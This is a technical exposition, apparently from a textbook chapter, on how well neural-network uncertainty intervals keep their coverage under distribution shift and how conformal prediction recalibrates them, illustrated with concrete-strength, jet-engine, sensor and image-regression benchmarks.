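In *Beyond Car Sharing*, Lobato, Achir and Viana (2026) found that intervals from both MC dropout and deep ensembles contained the truth too often. They used the positions of Beijing taxis to predict how much computing power the vehicles near a mobile base station could offer one second later. They trained separate networks for each of 45 stations on four days of data, used a fifth day for tuning, and tested on the sixth. The nominal 95% intervals covered 99.0% of the true values for MC dropout, 98.1% for the ensemble and 95.7% for a variational network, with typical widths of 1,006, 313 and 287 trillion operations per second. A station that plans around the lower limit of an overly wide interval turns away work it could have done.

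The data may explain part of the excess coverage. The taxis reported their positions only every few minutes, and Lobato and colleagues assumed that a taxi stayed with its last station until the next report. The available capacity therefore stays constant between reports and then jumps. Suppose it stays the same in 99% of seconds and changes by one vehicle's share, 275 units, in the other 1%. A network that always predicted no change, with the correct variance, would predict a standard deviation of 27.5. Its 95% interval would be ±54 and its 50% interval ±19, and both would contain 99% of the outcomes.

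Tuning partly explains the variational network's good result. Lobato and colleagues rescaled its uncertainty on the fifth day to suit the 95% interval, and they describe this step only for that network. Its coverage was off by less than a percentage point at the 95% level, but by an average of 13 points across the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% levels. The errors at the other three levels must have averaged about 17 points, so the good score at 95% is not a reliable guide to the network's 80% interval.

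## What happens when new inputs differ from the training data?

Coverage usually falls, sometimes almost to zero. In a 2026 benchmark on engineering data, nominal 95% intervals from sampled networks contained about 96% of new values from the same source as the training data. The intervals contained 90 to 93% after a mild shift and 54 to 65% after a severe one.

### Three kinds of shift

The proportions of the inputs can change, as in the earlier example where a plant started making more fly-ash mixes and marginal coverage fell from 95% to 79%. The interval and coverage for each recipe stay the same. The sampled networks' predictions often differ more for rare recipes, so the average interval width may rise when those recipes become common, and an engineer who tracks it could notice the change.

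Suppose an engineer asks about a ten-year-old bridge pier, but the oldest block in the training table is one year old. No training point constrains the networks' predictions at ten years, so the spread of those predictions depends on how each network happens to extrapolate.

The relation between inputs and outputs can change even when the inputs don't. Suppose a new cement supplier makes every block weaker, although the recipes stay the same. The spread of the sampled predictions and the interval depend only on the recipe and the training data, so neither changes. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 6 MPa, intervals of ±11.8 MPa originally cover 95% of blocks. Coverage falls to 83% if all blocks become 6 MPa weaker, and to 48% if they become 12 MPa weaker. Only crushing some of the new blocks would reveal the problem.

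Real shifts often change both the inputs and how the output depends on them. For example, a cold winter can bring new combinations of temperature and humidity and also change how a sensor responds to them.

### Why the networks can agree and be wrong

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLU). Suppose a network's only input is the age t of a concrete block. A unit in the first hidden layer computes max(0, wt + b), whose graph is straight on each side of a bend at t = −b/w. Beyond the last bend in the layer, every unit is either zero or rising in a straight line, so their weighted sum is a straight line too. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the network's output eventually becomes a straight line. With several inputs, this happens along any straight path away from the data.

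This shows only that the predictions eventually become linear. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that the predictions tend to become linear close to the training data. They proved that the slope of a network with one hidden layer approaches a constant along any direction from the origin, and that the difference from that constant shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

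As a result, these networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well if the training inputs lay in all directions from the origin. They did much worse if, in training, one input never varied or several were always negative.

Concrete gains strength quickly at first and then levels off, so a network trained only on young blocks will probably predict too much strength for old ones. Suppose that five networks agree on 40 MPa at 28 days, the oldest age in the training data. Their slopes there average 0.3 MPa per day, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 180 days, the average prediction is

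40 + 0.3 × 152 = 85.6 MPa

and the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05 × 152 = 7.6 MPa. With a noise standard deviation of 5.2 MPa, the 95% interval runs from 68 to 104 MPa. If the real strength is 50 MPa, the interval misses it by a wide margin, even though it is nearly twice as wide as at 28 days. The spread grows with distance at a rate that depends on how much the slopes differ from each other. The error grows at a rate that depends on how far the average slope is from the truth, and nothing makes the two rates match.

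The learned noise variance is also unreliable beyond the training data. If the network outputs log σ², that output also follows a straight line there, so σ² grows or shrinks exponentially. In the example, a slope of −0.01 per day would reduce the noise standard deviation from 5.2 MPa at 28 days to 2.4 MPa at 180 days, and a slope of +0.01 would raise it to 11.1 MPa. The training data contain no blocks of that age, so training would not correct either value.

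A tanh unit levels off at −1 or 1, so the predictions of a network of tanh units settle to a constant far from the data. With smooth relatives of ReLU, a network may not behave like its individual units. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports measurements in which a GELU network's predictions diverged on both sides of the data, although a single GELU unit rises in a straight line on one side and goes to zero on the other.

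Networks can also agree too much in a gap between clusters of data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found this for an ensemble trained on resampled data. The paper also tested adding a random, untrained function to the predictions, which training has to cancel wherever there are data. This didn't help when the random function was a ReLU network, because such networks were nearly linear over the whole range, so fitting the data at the clusters also cancelled them in the gap. Random functions that varied over short distances kept the uncertainty there.

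On eight public datasets, the paper measured how often an unfamiliar input got a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Chance is 0.5, and the score was 0.84 with the fast-varying functions and 0.73 for the plain resampled ensemble. However, the plain ensemble's uncertainty correlated more strongly with the actual errors on those datasets, so a method that is better at spotting unfamiliar inputs isn't necessarily better at predicting the size of its errors.

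### An ingredient that never varied

Exact sampling from the posterior would not solve the problem either. Some inputs never vary in training, such as the corner pixels of scanned digits, which are always black. A weight that multiplies zero in every training example has no effect on the fit. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the posterior of such a weight is identical to its prior, however many examples there are. The same holds for any combination of inputs that is constant in the training data.

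Suppose none of the 1,030 concrete mixes contains a certain additive, and a new mix has 10 kg of it. In a linear model whose prior gives the additive's weight a standard deviation of 1 MPa per kg, the additive adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 10 MPa to the prediction. In a deep ensemble, weight decay pulls the additive's weights to zero in every member, so the additive doesn't change the predictions or widen the interval.

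The Bayesian interval seems better if the additive affects strength, since the training data contain no information about that effect. If the additive has no effect, the ensemble is better. Most of the tests by Izmailov and colleagues resemble the second case, because blurring an image or adding noise to it doesn't change what it shows. The tests measured classification accuracy, not coverage. A Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 44% of pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, although the Bayesian network was more than 5 points better on clean photographs.

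In a linear model, the additive would only widen the interval, but in a ReLU network it also shifts the average prediction, because max(0, a) keeps random increases in a and cuts off decreases that take it below zero.

To address this, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior improved accuracy on most of the altered images. But for regression, it would also narrow the interval for the mix with the new additive, so it helps only if new variation in the inputs is usually irrelevant to y.

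### A graded test on engineering data

An influential 2019 comparison under distribution shift by Ovadia and colleagues covered classification and, according to Kompa and colleagues, found deep ensembles the most robust. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested regression intervals from 12 methods on seven public datasets. The methods included MC dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles of five networks. All three used ReLU networks that output a mean and a noise variance, with intervals computed by moment matching.

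For each dataset, Lawal and colleagues chose a variable that might change in practice, such as the age of the concrete, and tested three degrees of shift:

- **No shift.** The test rows are a random 30% of the source data.
- **Mild shift.** Each row joins the source with a probability that falls as the variable rises, and the remaining rows form the test set. A row one standard deviation below the average has an 82% chance of joining the source, an average row 50%, and a row two standard deviations above 5%. Source and test data therefore overlap but have different proportions.
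- **Hard shift.** The networks train on one side of a threshold and predict on the other.

The mild shift was set up differently for the jet engines, by adding a fifth of the engines with the new fault to the source data. All settings were tuned on source data only, using the Winkler score, and everything was repeated with five random seeds.

The table lists the hard shifts. The second-to-last column gives the median growth in root-mean-square error across the 11 methods that always return an interval. The last column gives the coverage that a correct 95% interval would keep if its width didn't change, assuming Gaussian errors centred on zero.

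| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on | Growth in error | Coverage at unchanged width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older | 3.6 times | 41% |
| Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 times | 27% |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 times | 84% |
| Yacht resistance | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70 times | 2% |
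| Wear of a ship's turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times | 11% |
| Remaining life of jet engines | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4 times | 84% |
| Carbon monoxide from a street sensor | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 times | 67% |

The first five are extrapolations. In the last two, the inputs overlap almost entirely and the relation between x and y changes.

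The nominal 95% intervals from the sampled networks had the following average coverage. Widths and errors are shares of the range of the targets.

| | Deep ensemble | MC dropout | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, no shift | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Coverage, mild shift | 91% | 93% | 90% |
| Coverage, mild shift, worst group | 81% | 85% | 81% |
| Coverage, hard shift | 60% | 65% | 54% |
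| Average width, hard shift | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Typical error, no shift | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| Typical error, hard shift | 0.362 | 0.229 | 0.303 |

Without a shift, all three methods had at least 92% coverage on every dataset. This is much better than in Zhan and colleagues' tests in the previous section, perhaps because Lawal and colleagues stopped training early, which helps prevent the noise estimate from collapsing. Because coverage was high without the shift, the later misses come from the shift and not from a missing noise term.

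The mild shift lowered average coverage only a little, and for the three sampled methods the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Coverage in the worst groups was considerably lower. In the concrete, yacht and ship turbine data, the groups were bands of the shifting variable, such as age, so the worst group was typically the one furthest from most of the training data. Part of the gap between worst-group and average coverage is chance, since the lowest of several noisy estimates is always below their average. With the group sizes here, chance would explain roughly two of the eight to ten percentage points.

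Under the hard shift, the 11 methods averaged between 40% and 75% coverage. Their rankings by Winkler score varied so much between datasets that Lawal and colleagues could not detect a systematic difference between the methods, though with seven datasets they could easily have missed a real one.

MC dropout's higher coverage does not mean that it is better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, because its intervals had nearly constant width in the earlier experiments and its errors were about a third smaller than the ensemble's. The ensemble's intervals were wider on average, but the extra width was too small or in the wrong place to cover its larger errors.

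Linear extrapolation sometimes works. In one run on the heating data, the ensemble's average prediction for buildings with 40% glazing was 24.5 kWh per square metre, compared with a measured 25.4. A Gaussian process predicted 21.9, because its predictions return to the prior mean away from the data. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed, every method's errors grew enormously. An engineer can't tell from the training data whether linear extrapolation will work.

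### Extrapolation against a changed relation

Averaged over the 11 methods, coverage was 46% on the five extrapolations and 81% on the two datasets where the relation changed. Intervals that kept their width would have covered about 33% and 76% (last column of the table of shifts). The intervals therefore widened somewhat on average, but not nearly enough to reach the intended coverage.

The difference between 46% and 81% reflects the size of these particular shifts more than their type. The power plant data are an extrapolation, but the errors grew only 1.4-fold, the same as for the jet engines. Across all methods and datasets, the growth in error had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the loss of coverage. Also, only two datasets had a changed relation. A new supplier that made concrete 20 MPa weaker would reduce coverage as much as many extrapolations do.

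A change in the relation between inputs and output is harder to notice than a change in the range of the inputs. In the sensor dataset, a device on an Italian street recorded temperature, humidity, and the responses of five chemical sensors. From these, the networks had to predict the carbon monoxide reading of a certified instrument next to the device. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter hours fell outside the earlier range, but winter conditions and ageing changed how the sensor responses related to carbon monoxide.

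In one run, the deep ensemble's intervals covered 77 to 84% of the hours in each month from December to March. On held-out hours from before December, intervals from the ensemble and three other methods covered 93 to 97%. Coverage fell as soon as the season changed and stayed low, so a test in November would have given no warning. The operator could detect the drop only by comparing new predictions with readings from the certified instrument.

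### Widths in the right order but on the wrong scale

Lawal and colleagues also checked whether wider intervals went with larger errors. For the deep ensemble under the hard shift, the median rank correlation between interval width and absolute error across datasets was 0.65. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking predictions by width and by error gives the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

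A rank correlation is unaffected by scale. Suppose a method predicts standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 MPa for four blocks, and the errors are 4, 8, 12 and 16 MPa. The rank correlation is 1, but every error is four standard deviations and no 95% interval contains the true value. The ensemble had a milder version of this problem. If all its widths were too small by the same factor and the errors were Gaussian, 60% coverage would mean they needed to be about 2.3 times as wide. The actual factor varies from dataset to dataset and can't be known without measurements from the new conditions.

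The ordering is still useful, for example for choosing which blocks to crush first, but it doesn't always hold. The clearest counterexamples come from networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. These calculations are deterministic, so the spread has to account for the entire error.

*On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) describes 30 networks trained on liquid silicon. On liquid test data, the spread of their predictions was a reasonable guide to the error. On three solid forms of silicon, the error was large and almost constant as the volume changed, while the spread varied widely and was essentially unrelated to the error.

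Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained tanh networks on diamond, graphite and graphene. They built ensembles of 100 in four ways: resampled data, dropout, different random starts, and snapshots from a single training run. They then calculated each crystal's energy while stretching and compressing it by up to 10%.

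For all four kinds of ensemble, the spread often levelled off or shrank as the errors grew. Most of the reference energies for diamond lay outside the one-standard-deviation band, when about a third would normally do so. The predicted energy of stretched diamond also flattened when it should have risen, as one would expect from saturated tanh units. Diamond was in the training data, but the atomic arrangements in the stretched and compressed crystals hardly overlapped with those in training. Using a large ensemble or a different source of randomness therefore didn't help.

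In four case studies, Kahle and Zipoli (2021), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, found that ensembles were often overconfident on unfamiliar data. They concluded that the ensembles need to be adjusted separately for each combination of material and network. They also found some evidence that sampling the posterior with Monte Carlo methods gives better uncertainty estimates.

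### Why tuning doesn't help with a hard shift

Lawal and colleagues compared the tuned settings with the defaults in 280 cases (eight methods, seven datasets and five seeds). For each case they asked whether a better Winkler score on source validation data went with a better score on the test data:

| | No shift | Mild shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the two improvements | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
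| Cases in which tuning beat the defaults | 59% | 58% | 49% |

Under the hard shift, tuning did no better than chance. This makes sense because two settings can give nearly the same predictions on the source data and very different ones beyond it. For example, weight decay removes disagreement between ensemble members in directions the data don't cover, and we can't tell from source validation points whether that disagreement was needed.

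The effect was largest for the Gaussian process, where the setting is the kernel, a function that determines how quickly predictions at two inputs become unrelated as the inputs move apart. On the ship data, the default kernel gave 100% coverage with intervals twice as wide as the range of the targets, while the tuned kernel gave 80% coverage with narrower intervals. On the heating data, tuning raised coverage from 8% to 48%. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that what happens beyond the training range is at least explicit in the kernel, while in neural networks it is implicit.

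Lawal and colleagues used one threshold per dataset, at most 3,000 training rows and eight settings per network method. A larger search might find better networks, but it would still have no data from the other side of the threshold. Lawal and colleagues recommend testing on a split along the variable that will change in use, such as training on young concrete and testing on old. This seems like good advice when some old concrete is available to test. Otherwise, people still have to rely on physical knowledge, such as the fact that strength levels off with age.

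### Photographs, scans and satellite images

Large image networks lose coverage under shift as well. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, trained networks to predict a number from an image, for instance how many cells it shows. They had between 6,592 and 20,614 training images per dataset. Before testing, they adjusted the width of every method's intervals so that exactly 90% of the validation images were covered. The results for ensembles of five networks with a learned noise variance were as follows:

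| Task | Difference between training and test | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Count cells | None | 90% |
| Count cells | Trained on 50–150 cells, tested on 1–200 | 59% |
| Count cells | No training images with 50–150 cells | 71% |
| Angle of a chair | None | 91% |
| Angle of a chair | Trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 62% |
| Angle of a chair | No training images with 30–60° | 73% |
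| Wealth from satellite images | Other African countries | 87% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Other scans from the same collection | 87% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Austria, then Australia | 82% |
| Building area from the air | Two US cities, then rural Austria | 81% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Contracted hearts, then relaxed ones | 80% |
| Area of cell nuclei | Other hospitals | 55% |

The synthetic tasks allow a rough estimate of coverage on the unfamiliar images alone. If the cell counts and angles are spread evenly over their ranges, and the intervals cover 90% of the images inside the training range, then coverage beyond the ends of that range is about 27% for cells and 5% for chairs. In the gaps it is about 51% and 39%. The networks do better in the gaps, but the intervals are far too narrow in both cases. When Gustafsson and colleagues increased the shift in steps, coverage fell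 with each step.

Coverage was mostly better on the real datasets, probably because the shifts were smaller. The exception was the nuclei dataset, where an ensemble without a learned noise variance had 81% coverage, compared with 55% for the one with it. The learned variance could have been too low on slides that another hospital had stained differently, but Gustafsson and colleagues leave the cause open. On the heart, skin and building tasks, the ensemble with the learned variance had better coverage.

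They also tried using the spread to decide when not to make a prediction, rejecting any image on which the networks disagreed more than they did on 95% of the validation images. This helped with three of the four synthetic shifts. With chairs beyond the training angles, for example, they rejected 23% of the images, and coverage on the rest rose from 62% to 75%. With the gap in the cell counts, they rejected 9%, and coverage on the rest fell from 71% to 68%. On the nuclei, they rejected only 5%, and coverage stayed at about 55%.

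The method rejected 31% of the heart scan images, and coverage was 76% on the remaining images, compared with 80% on all of them. This implies that the intervals contained the true value for about 87% of the rejected images. Where the networks disagreed, their intervals were usually wide enough to contain the true value, and misses were more common where they agreed.

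## Can recalibration give the intervals a guarantee?

Yes, but it can guarantee only marginal coverage, and only if the new data are exchangeable with a calibration set, a group of labelled points kept out of training. Conformal prediction then guarantees at least 95% coverage for any network. Simpler corrections often give intervals of similar width, but without a proven guarantee.

### Rescaling the widths

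The simplest correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same factor c. Let μ̄ be the pooled mean at an input and s the pooled standard deviation, √(V_model + V_noise). For Gaussian errors, the factor with the highest likelihood satisfies

c² = average of (y − μ̄)² / s²

over the calibration set. If the errors are typically 1.4 times as large as s, then c = 1.4 and the 95% interval becomes μ̄ ± 2.74 s.

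Even with unlimited calibration data, this gives the right coverage only if the errors divided by s are Gaussian. Suppose s is correct for half of all concrete mixes and three times too small for the other half. Then c² = (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the interval is μ̄ ± 4.38 s. It covers practically all of the blocks in the first half and 86% of those in the second, or 92.8% overall.

An engineer could avoid the Gaussian assumption by choosing the smallest c that puts 95% of the calibration points inside their intervals. On average this c is slightly too small, because it is chosen to fit the calibration points themselves. With 20 calibration points, the smallest c that covers 19 of them covers a new point only 19/21 = 90.5% of the time, as explained below.

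In 2018, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed remapping the nominal levels instead. Their method computes, for each calibration point, the probability that the forecast gave to values up to the observed y. If the forecasts were right, 2.5% of these probabilities would be below 0.025. Suppose that 6% are below 0.025 and 2.5% are below 0.007. The corrected lower limit of the 95% interval is then the forecast's 0.7% point, which for a Gaussian is 2.46 standard deviations below the mean instead of 1.96. The upper limit is corrected separately, so the interval can become asymmetric. A curve fitted to all levels corrects the 50% and 80% intervals too.

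As calibration data from the right source increase, the remapped levels approach the correct ones. With 100 points, however, only two or three determine each end of a 95% interval. In *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, Papadopoulos (2023) notes that recalibrating a whole distribution takes a substantial share of the data and can work poorly when data are limited. He also says that methods which scale a Gaussian process's standard deviation can't guarantee coverage when the model is wrong.

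### Choosing the factor by rank

Conformal prediction also uses one common factor, but chooses it by a rule that comes with a proof. The "split" version works as follows:

1. Train the networks on one part of the data and fix all settings.
2. For each of the n calibration points, compute the score r = |y − μ̄| / s.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
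4. For a new input, report μ̄ ± q s.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95, so q is the 95th smallest score. If q = 2.6, the interval is a third wider than μ̄ ± 1.96 s. For a mix with a predicted strength of 40 MPa and s = 4.5 MPa, the interval widens from 31–49 MPa to 28–52 MPa. If the original intervals were too wide, q would be below 1.96 and they would shrink.

The proof compares the new point's score with the calibration scores. The networks are fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set, so each score depends only on its own data point. If the n + 1 points are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 (ignoring ties). The new value is inside the interval exactly when its score is at most q, which happens exactly when its rank is k or lower. Therefore

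P{ y is inside μ̄ ± q s } = k / (n + 1) = 95/100

In general, k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

The proof assumes nothing about the prior, the noise or the quality of the networks. Even an untrained network would get 95% coverage, though with very wide intervals. This explains why conformal prediction brought the coverage of very different methods close to 90% in Dewolf and colleagues' tests.

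The 95% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new points. For independent data, the true coverage from a given set of 99 calibration points varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 999 points, the standard deviation is 0.7. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration points. With 18, k would be 19, more than the number of points, so only an infinite interval would satisfy the guarantee.

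Points held out for calibration also can't be used for training. An older version, full conformal prediction, uses every point for both purposes. It adds the new input to the training data with a candidate value of y, retrains, computes every point's score, and keeps the candidate unless the new point's score is among the largest 5%. Retraining an ensemble for every candidate strength is impractical. Papadopoulos found a shortcut for Gaussian processes, where each score is a piecewise linear function of the candidate value, so a computer has to check only finitely many candidates.

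### What the sampled networks contribute

The proof works for any score fixed in advance. If the score is the plain error |y − μ̄|, every interval has the same width. Dividing this error by s makes the width vary with the input, which is the sampled networks' main contribution to a calibrated interval.

Suppose that 90% of mixes are ordinary and have errors with a standard deviation of 4 MPa, while the other 10% are unusual and have errors with a standard deviation of 8 MPa. With Gaussian errors and plenty of calibration data, three choices of s give these intervals:

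| Predicted standard deviation s | Interval, ordinary mixes | Coverage | Interval, unusual mixes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all mixes | ±8.9 MPa | 97% | ±8.9 MPa | 73% |
| Twice as large for unusual mixes | ±7.8 MPa | 95% | ±15.7 MPa | 95% |
| Twice as large for ordinary mixes | ±11.6 MPa | 99.6% | ±5.8 MPa | 53% |

Marginal coverage is 95% in every row. Conformal prediction corrects the overall scale of the intervals but doesn't change which ones are wider, so if the networks disagree most about the mixes they predict best, the calibrated intervals will still be widest for those mixes. No method can guarantee 95% coverage at every input for every distribution.

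Calibration can hide a missing noise term. In the five-network example, the standard deviation was 1.10 MPa with the noise and 0.46 MPa without it. If 1.10 is correct, an engineer who leaves out the noise gets a q of about 4.7 instead of 1.96, and the average coverage is still right. But the width at each input is then proportional to the disagreement among five networks, which may be unrelated to the noise. It is better to add the noise variance before computing the scores.

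### One network with quantile outputs

A single network can also produce widths that vary with the input if it predicts the limits of the interval directly. To learn the value Q that y stays below with probability τ, training minimises

τ (y − Q) when y is above Q, and (1 − τ)(Q − y) when y is below Q

For τ = 0.975, a point above Q adds 39 times as much loss as a point equally far below it. The average loss is lowest when τ P(y > Q) = (1 − τ) P(y < Q), so P(y < Q) = τ. A second output with τ = 0.025 gives the lower limit.

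These limits L and U have no guaranteed coverage either, since they come from a finite training set. Romano, Patterson and Candès added a conformal step in 2019. Their score is the larger of L − y and y − U, which is positive if y is outside the limits and negative if it is inside. The final interval runs from L − q to U + q, and the rank argument applies unchanged.

Prediction takes one pass, and the interval can be skewed, which suits data like the waiting times, where the Gaussian interval started below zero. But the two outputs describe only the spread of y around the function, so the interval won't necessarily widen where training data are missing.

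Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, applied the same calibration to both kinds of predictor, with a target of 90% coverage. They compared MC dropout with 100 passes, ensembles of 15 networks, and a network with 99 quantile outputs, all forecasting the next value of a time series. On an artificial sine wave with varying noise, dropout's raw intervals had far too little coverage, and calibration restored it. The quantile network gave the best intervals, with a modified Winkler score, which adds a penalty for low coverage, of about 0.60, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for intervals of constant width. The paper is inconsistent about whether the training data contained the noise, which matters because a network can't learn the shape of noise that was absent from its training data.

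In a second test, Schweizer and colleagues added new waves to the test data only. The quantile network did not reach the target coverage with any score, while the dropout passes spread further apart, which improved their coverage. But this was one artificial series, and in other experiments dropout's spread hardly changed in unfamiliar regions. On real solar and wind power data, which have many values near zero, calibrated quantile outputs were consistently better than dropout and ensembles. On one solar series, making the widths vary with the input improved the quantile network's score from 0.36 to about 0.22.

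### Raw and calibrated intervals with little data

For the CT lesion forecasts described earlier, Kong measured the intervals before and after conformal calibration. The networks trained on 84 patients, the calibration set had 19 patients with 27 lesions, and the test set had 26 patients with 38 lesions. The target was the change in the logarithm of a lesion's volume between two scans. The nominal level was 95%:

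| | Raw coverage | Raw width | Calibrated coverage | Calibrated width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 99.7% | 2.30 | 100% | 2.79 |
| MC dropout | 100% | 2.88 | 100% | 3.28 |
| Gaussian process | 94.7% | 2.45 | 94.7% | 2.60 |

Calibration widened intervals that already had enough coverage. Lesions in the same patient are related, so Kong used one score per patient, the largest among that patient's lesions. With 19 patients, k is ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so q was the largest of the 19 scores. For the ensemble, the raw interval ran from about a third to three times the forecast volume, and the calibrated one from a quarter to four times.

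In exchange, a theorem guarantees that, for a new patient from the same population, all lesions will be inside their calibrated intervals with a probability of at least 95%. The raw intervals have no such guarantee. They did well on 38 lesions, but that is too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 100%. The widths also did little to identify difficult cases. For the ensemble, the rank correlation between calibrated width and error was 0.04.

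In *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles*, Matlia, Moya and Lin (2026) handled related points differently. Their networks take in a whole function, such as the voltage in a power grid over several seconds, and predict another. The networks are designed for quantum computers but were simulated on ordinary ones. They divided each error by the standard deviation of the predictions from four or eight networks and pooled the scores from all points on all calibration functions. They treated whole functions as exchangeable but assumed nothing about how points on the same function are related.

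Their theorem gives a lower bound on the expected share of a new function's points inside the intervals. If there are K calibration functions with M points each and q is at least the r-th smallest of the K × M scores, the bound is

r / ((K + 1) M)

In one test, K = 50, M = 30 and r = 1,350, so the bound is 88.2% for a 90% target. Using the 1,377th smallest score instead of the 1,350th would raise the bound to 90%. For a given target, adding calibration functions brings the bound closer to the target, but measuring more points on each function barely changes it. Across seven tests without simulated hardware noise, measured coverage was between 88.4% and 92.1%. One result, 89.0%, was below its bound of 89.6%, which is possible because the bound applies to the average over many calibration and test sets.

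### One engine, many rows

Someone who ignores such groups can lose the guarantee without noticing. In the simulated jet-engine data of Lawal and colleagues, each engine contributes a long series of rows, and the task is to predict how many cycles it has left. Normally they put all rows of an engine in either the training set or the calibration set. They then repeated the calibration after splitting the rows at random, so that the same engine could appear in both. They tested each version on new engines with the same kind of fault, so there was no shift:

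| Method (nominal 95%) | Coverage, split by engine | Coverage, split by row | Interval width, by engine | Interval width, by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-width conformal | 96% | 90% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Conformal quantile trees | 95% | 93% | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Interval widths are given as fractions of the target's range. A model that has trained on some of an engine's rows predicts that engine's other rows more accurately than it predicts rows from a new engine. This makes the calibration scores too small, and therefore q too small. Coverage fell short most in particular bands of remaining life. For constant-width intervals, coverage in the worst band fell from 90% to 78%.

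The same applies to concrete if a lab crushes several blocks from each batch. An engineer who wants intervals for new batches has to keep all the results from a batch together when splitting the data.

### Calibrated intervals after a shift

Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026), in *SteelAgent*, report how far coverage can fall when whole groups are missing from the training and calibration data. They predicted the tensile strength of steel from its composition and heat treatment, using gradient boosting (a sequence of small decision trees) and conformal quantile intervals with a nominal level of 90%:

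| What the test set contained | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen records | 91.0% | 378 MPa |
| Grades of steel absent from training | 83.1% | 357 MPa |
| Families of steel absent from training | 76.1% | 385 MPa |
| Data sources absent from training | 37.6% | 412 MPa |

The intervals had nearly the same average width in all four tests, so their width did not reveal any loss of coverage. The tests did not use sampled networks, but the proof holds for any predictor as long as the data are exchangeable.

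Volkov and colleagues also simulated twelve groups of data using a known function. Coverage was 90.6% when test points were chosen at random. When two entire groups were held out, coverage averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points across repetitions. An unfamiliar group can therefore reduce coverage slightly or severely. They point out that a change in the inputs does not reduce coverage if the errors keep the same size.

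The graded tests of Lawal and colleagues show the same decline. Their conformal methods used trees and Gaussian processes, and the table includes the uncalibrated deep ensemble for comparison. All intervals were nominally 95%:

| | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-width conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
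| Conformal quantile trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Deep ensemble, uncalibrated | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |

Without a shift, the conformal methods had at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset, consistent with the theorem. Under the hard shift, the conformal Gaussian process did best, but its intervals were on average two thirds as wide as the range of the targets. The two tree methods covered only 3 to 4% of the buildings with 40% glazing. A tree predicts the same value for every input beyond its last split, so the predictions did not change between 25% and 40% glazing, and q was calculated from buildings that the trees predicted well.

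Lawal and colleagues did not test whether rescaling would restore the coverage of the deep ensemble, whose widths still tracked its errors fairly well. Rescaling would probably help little if the calibration data came from the old conditions. The ensemble already covered 96% there, so the fitted factor would be close to 1, far below the factor of about 2.3 estimated earlier for the hard shift.

### Weighting the calibration points

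If the new conditions are known in advance, an engineer can give more weight to the calibration points that resemble them. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas proved in 2019 that this restores marginal coverage under three assumptions. The relation between x and y must be unchanged. Every input that occurs in use must also be possible in the calibration source. Finally, the engineer must know the weight

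w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x in the calibration source)

Each calibration score gets the weight of its input. The new point gets weight w(x) and an infinite score, because its error is unknown. Then q is the score at which the accumulated weight, added from the smallest score up, reaches 95% of the total. If the new point has more than 5% of the total weight, no finite score reaches 95%, and the interval is infinite.

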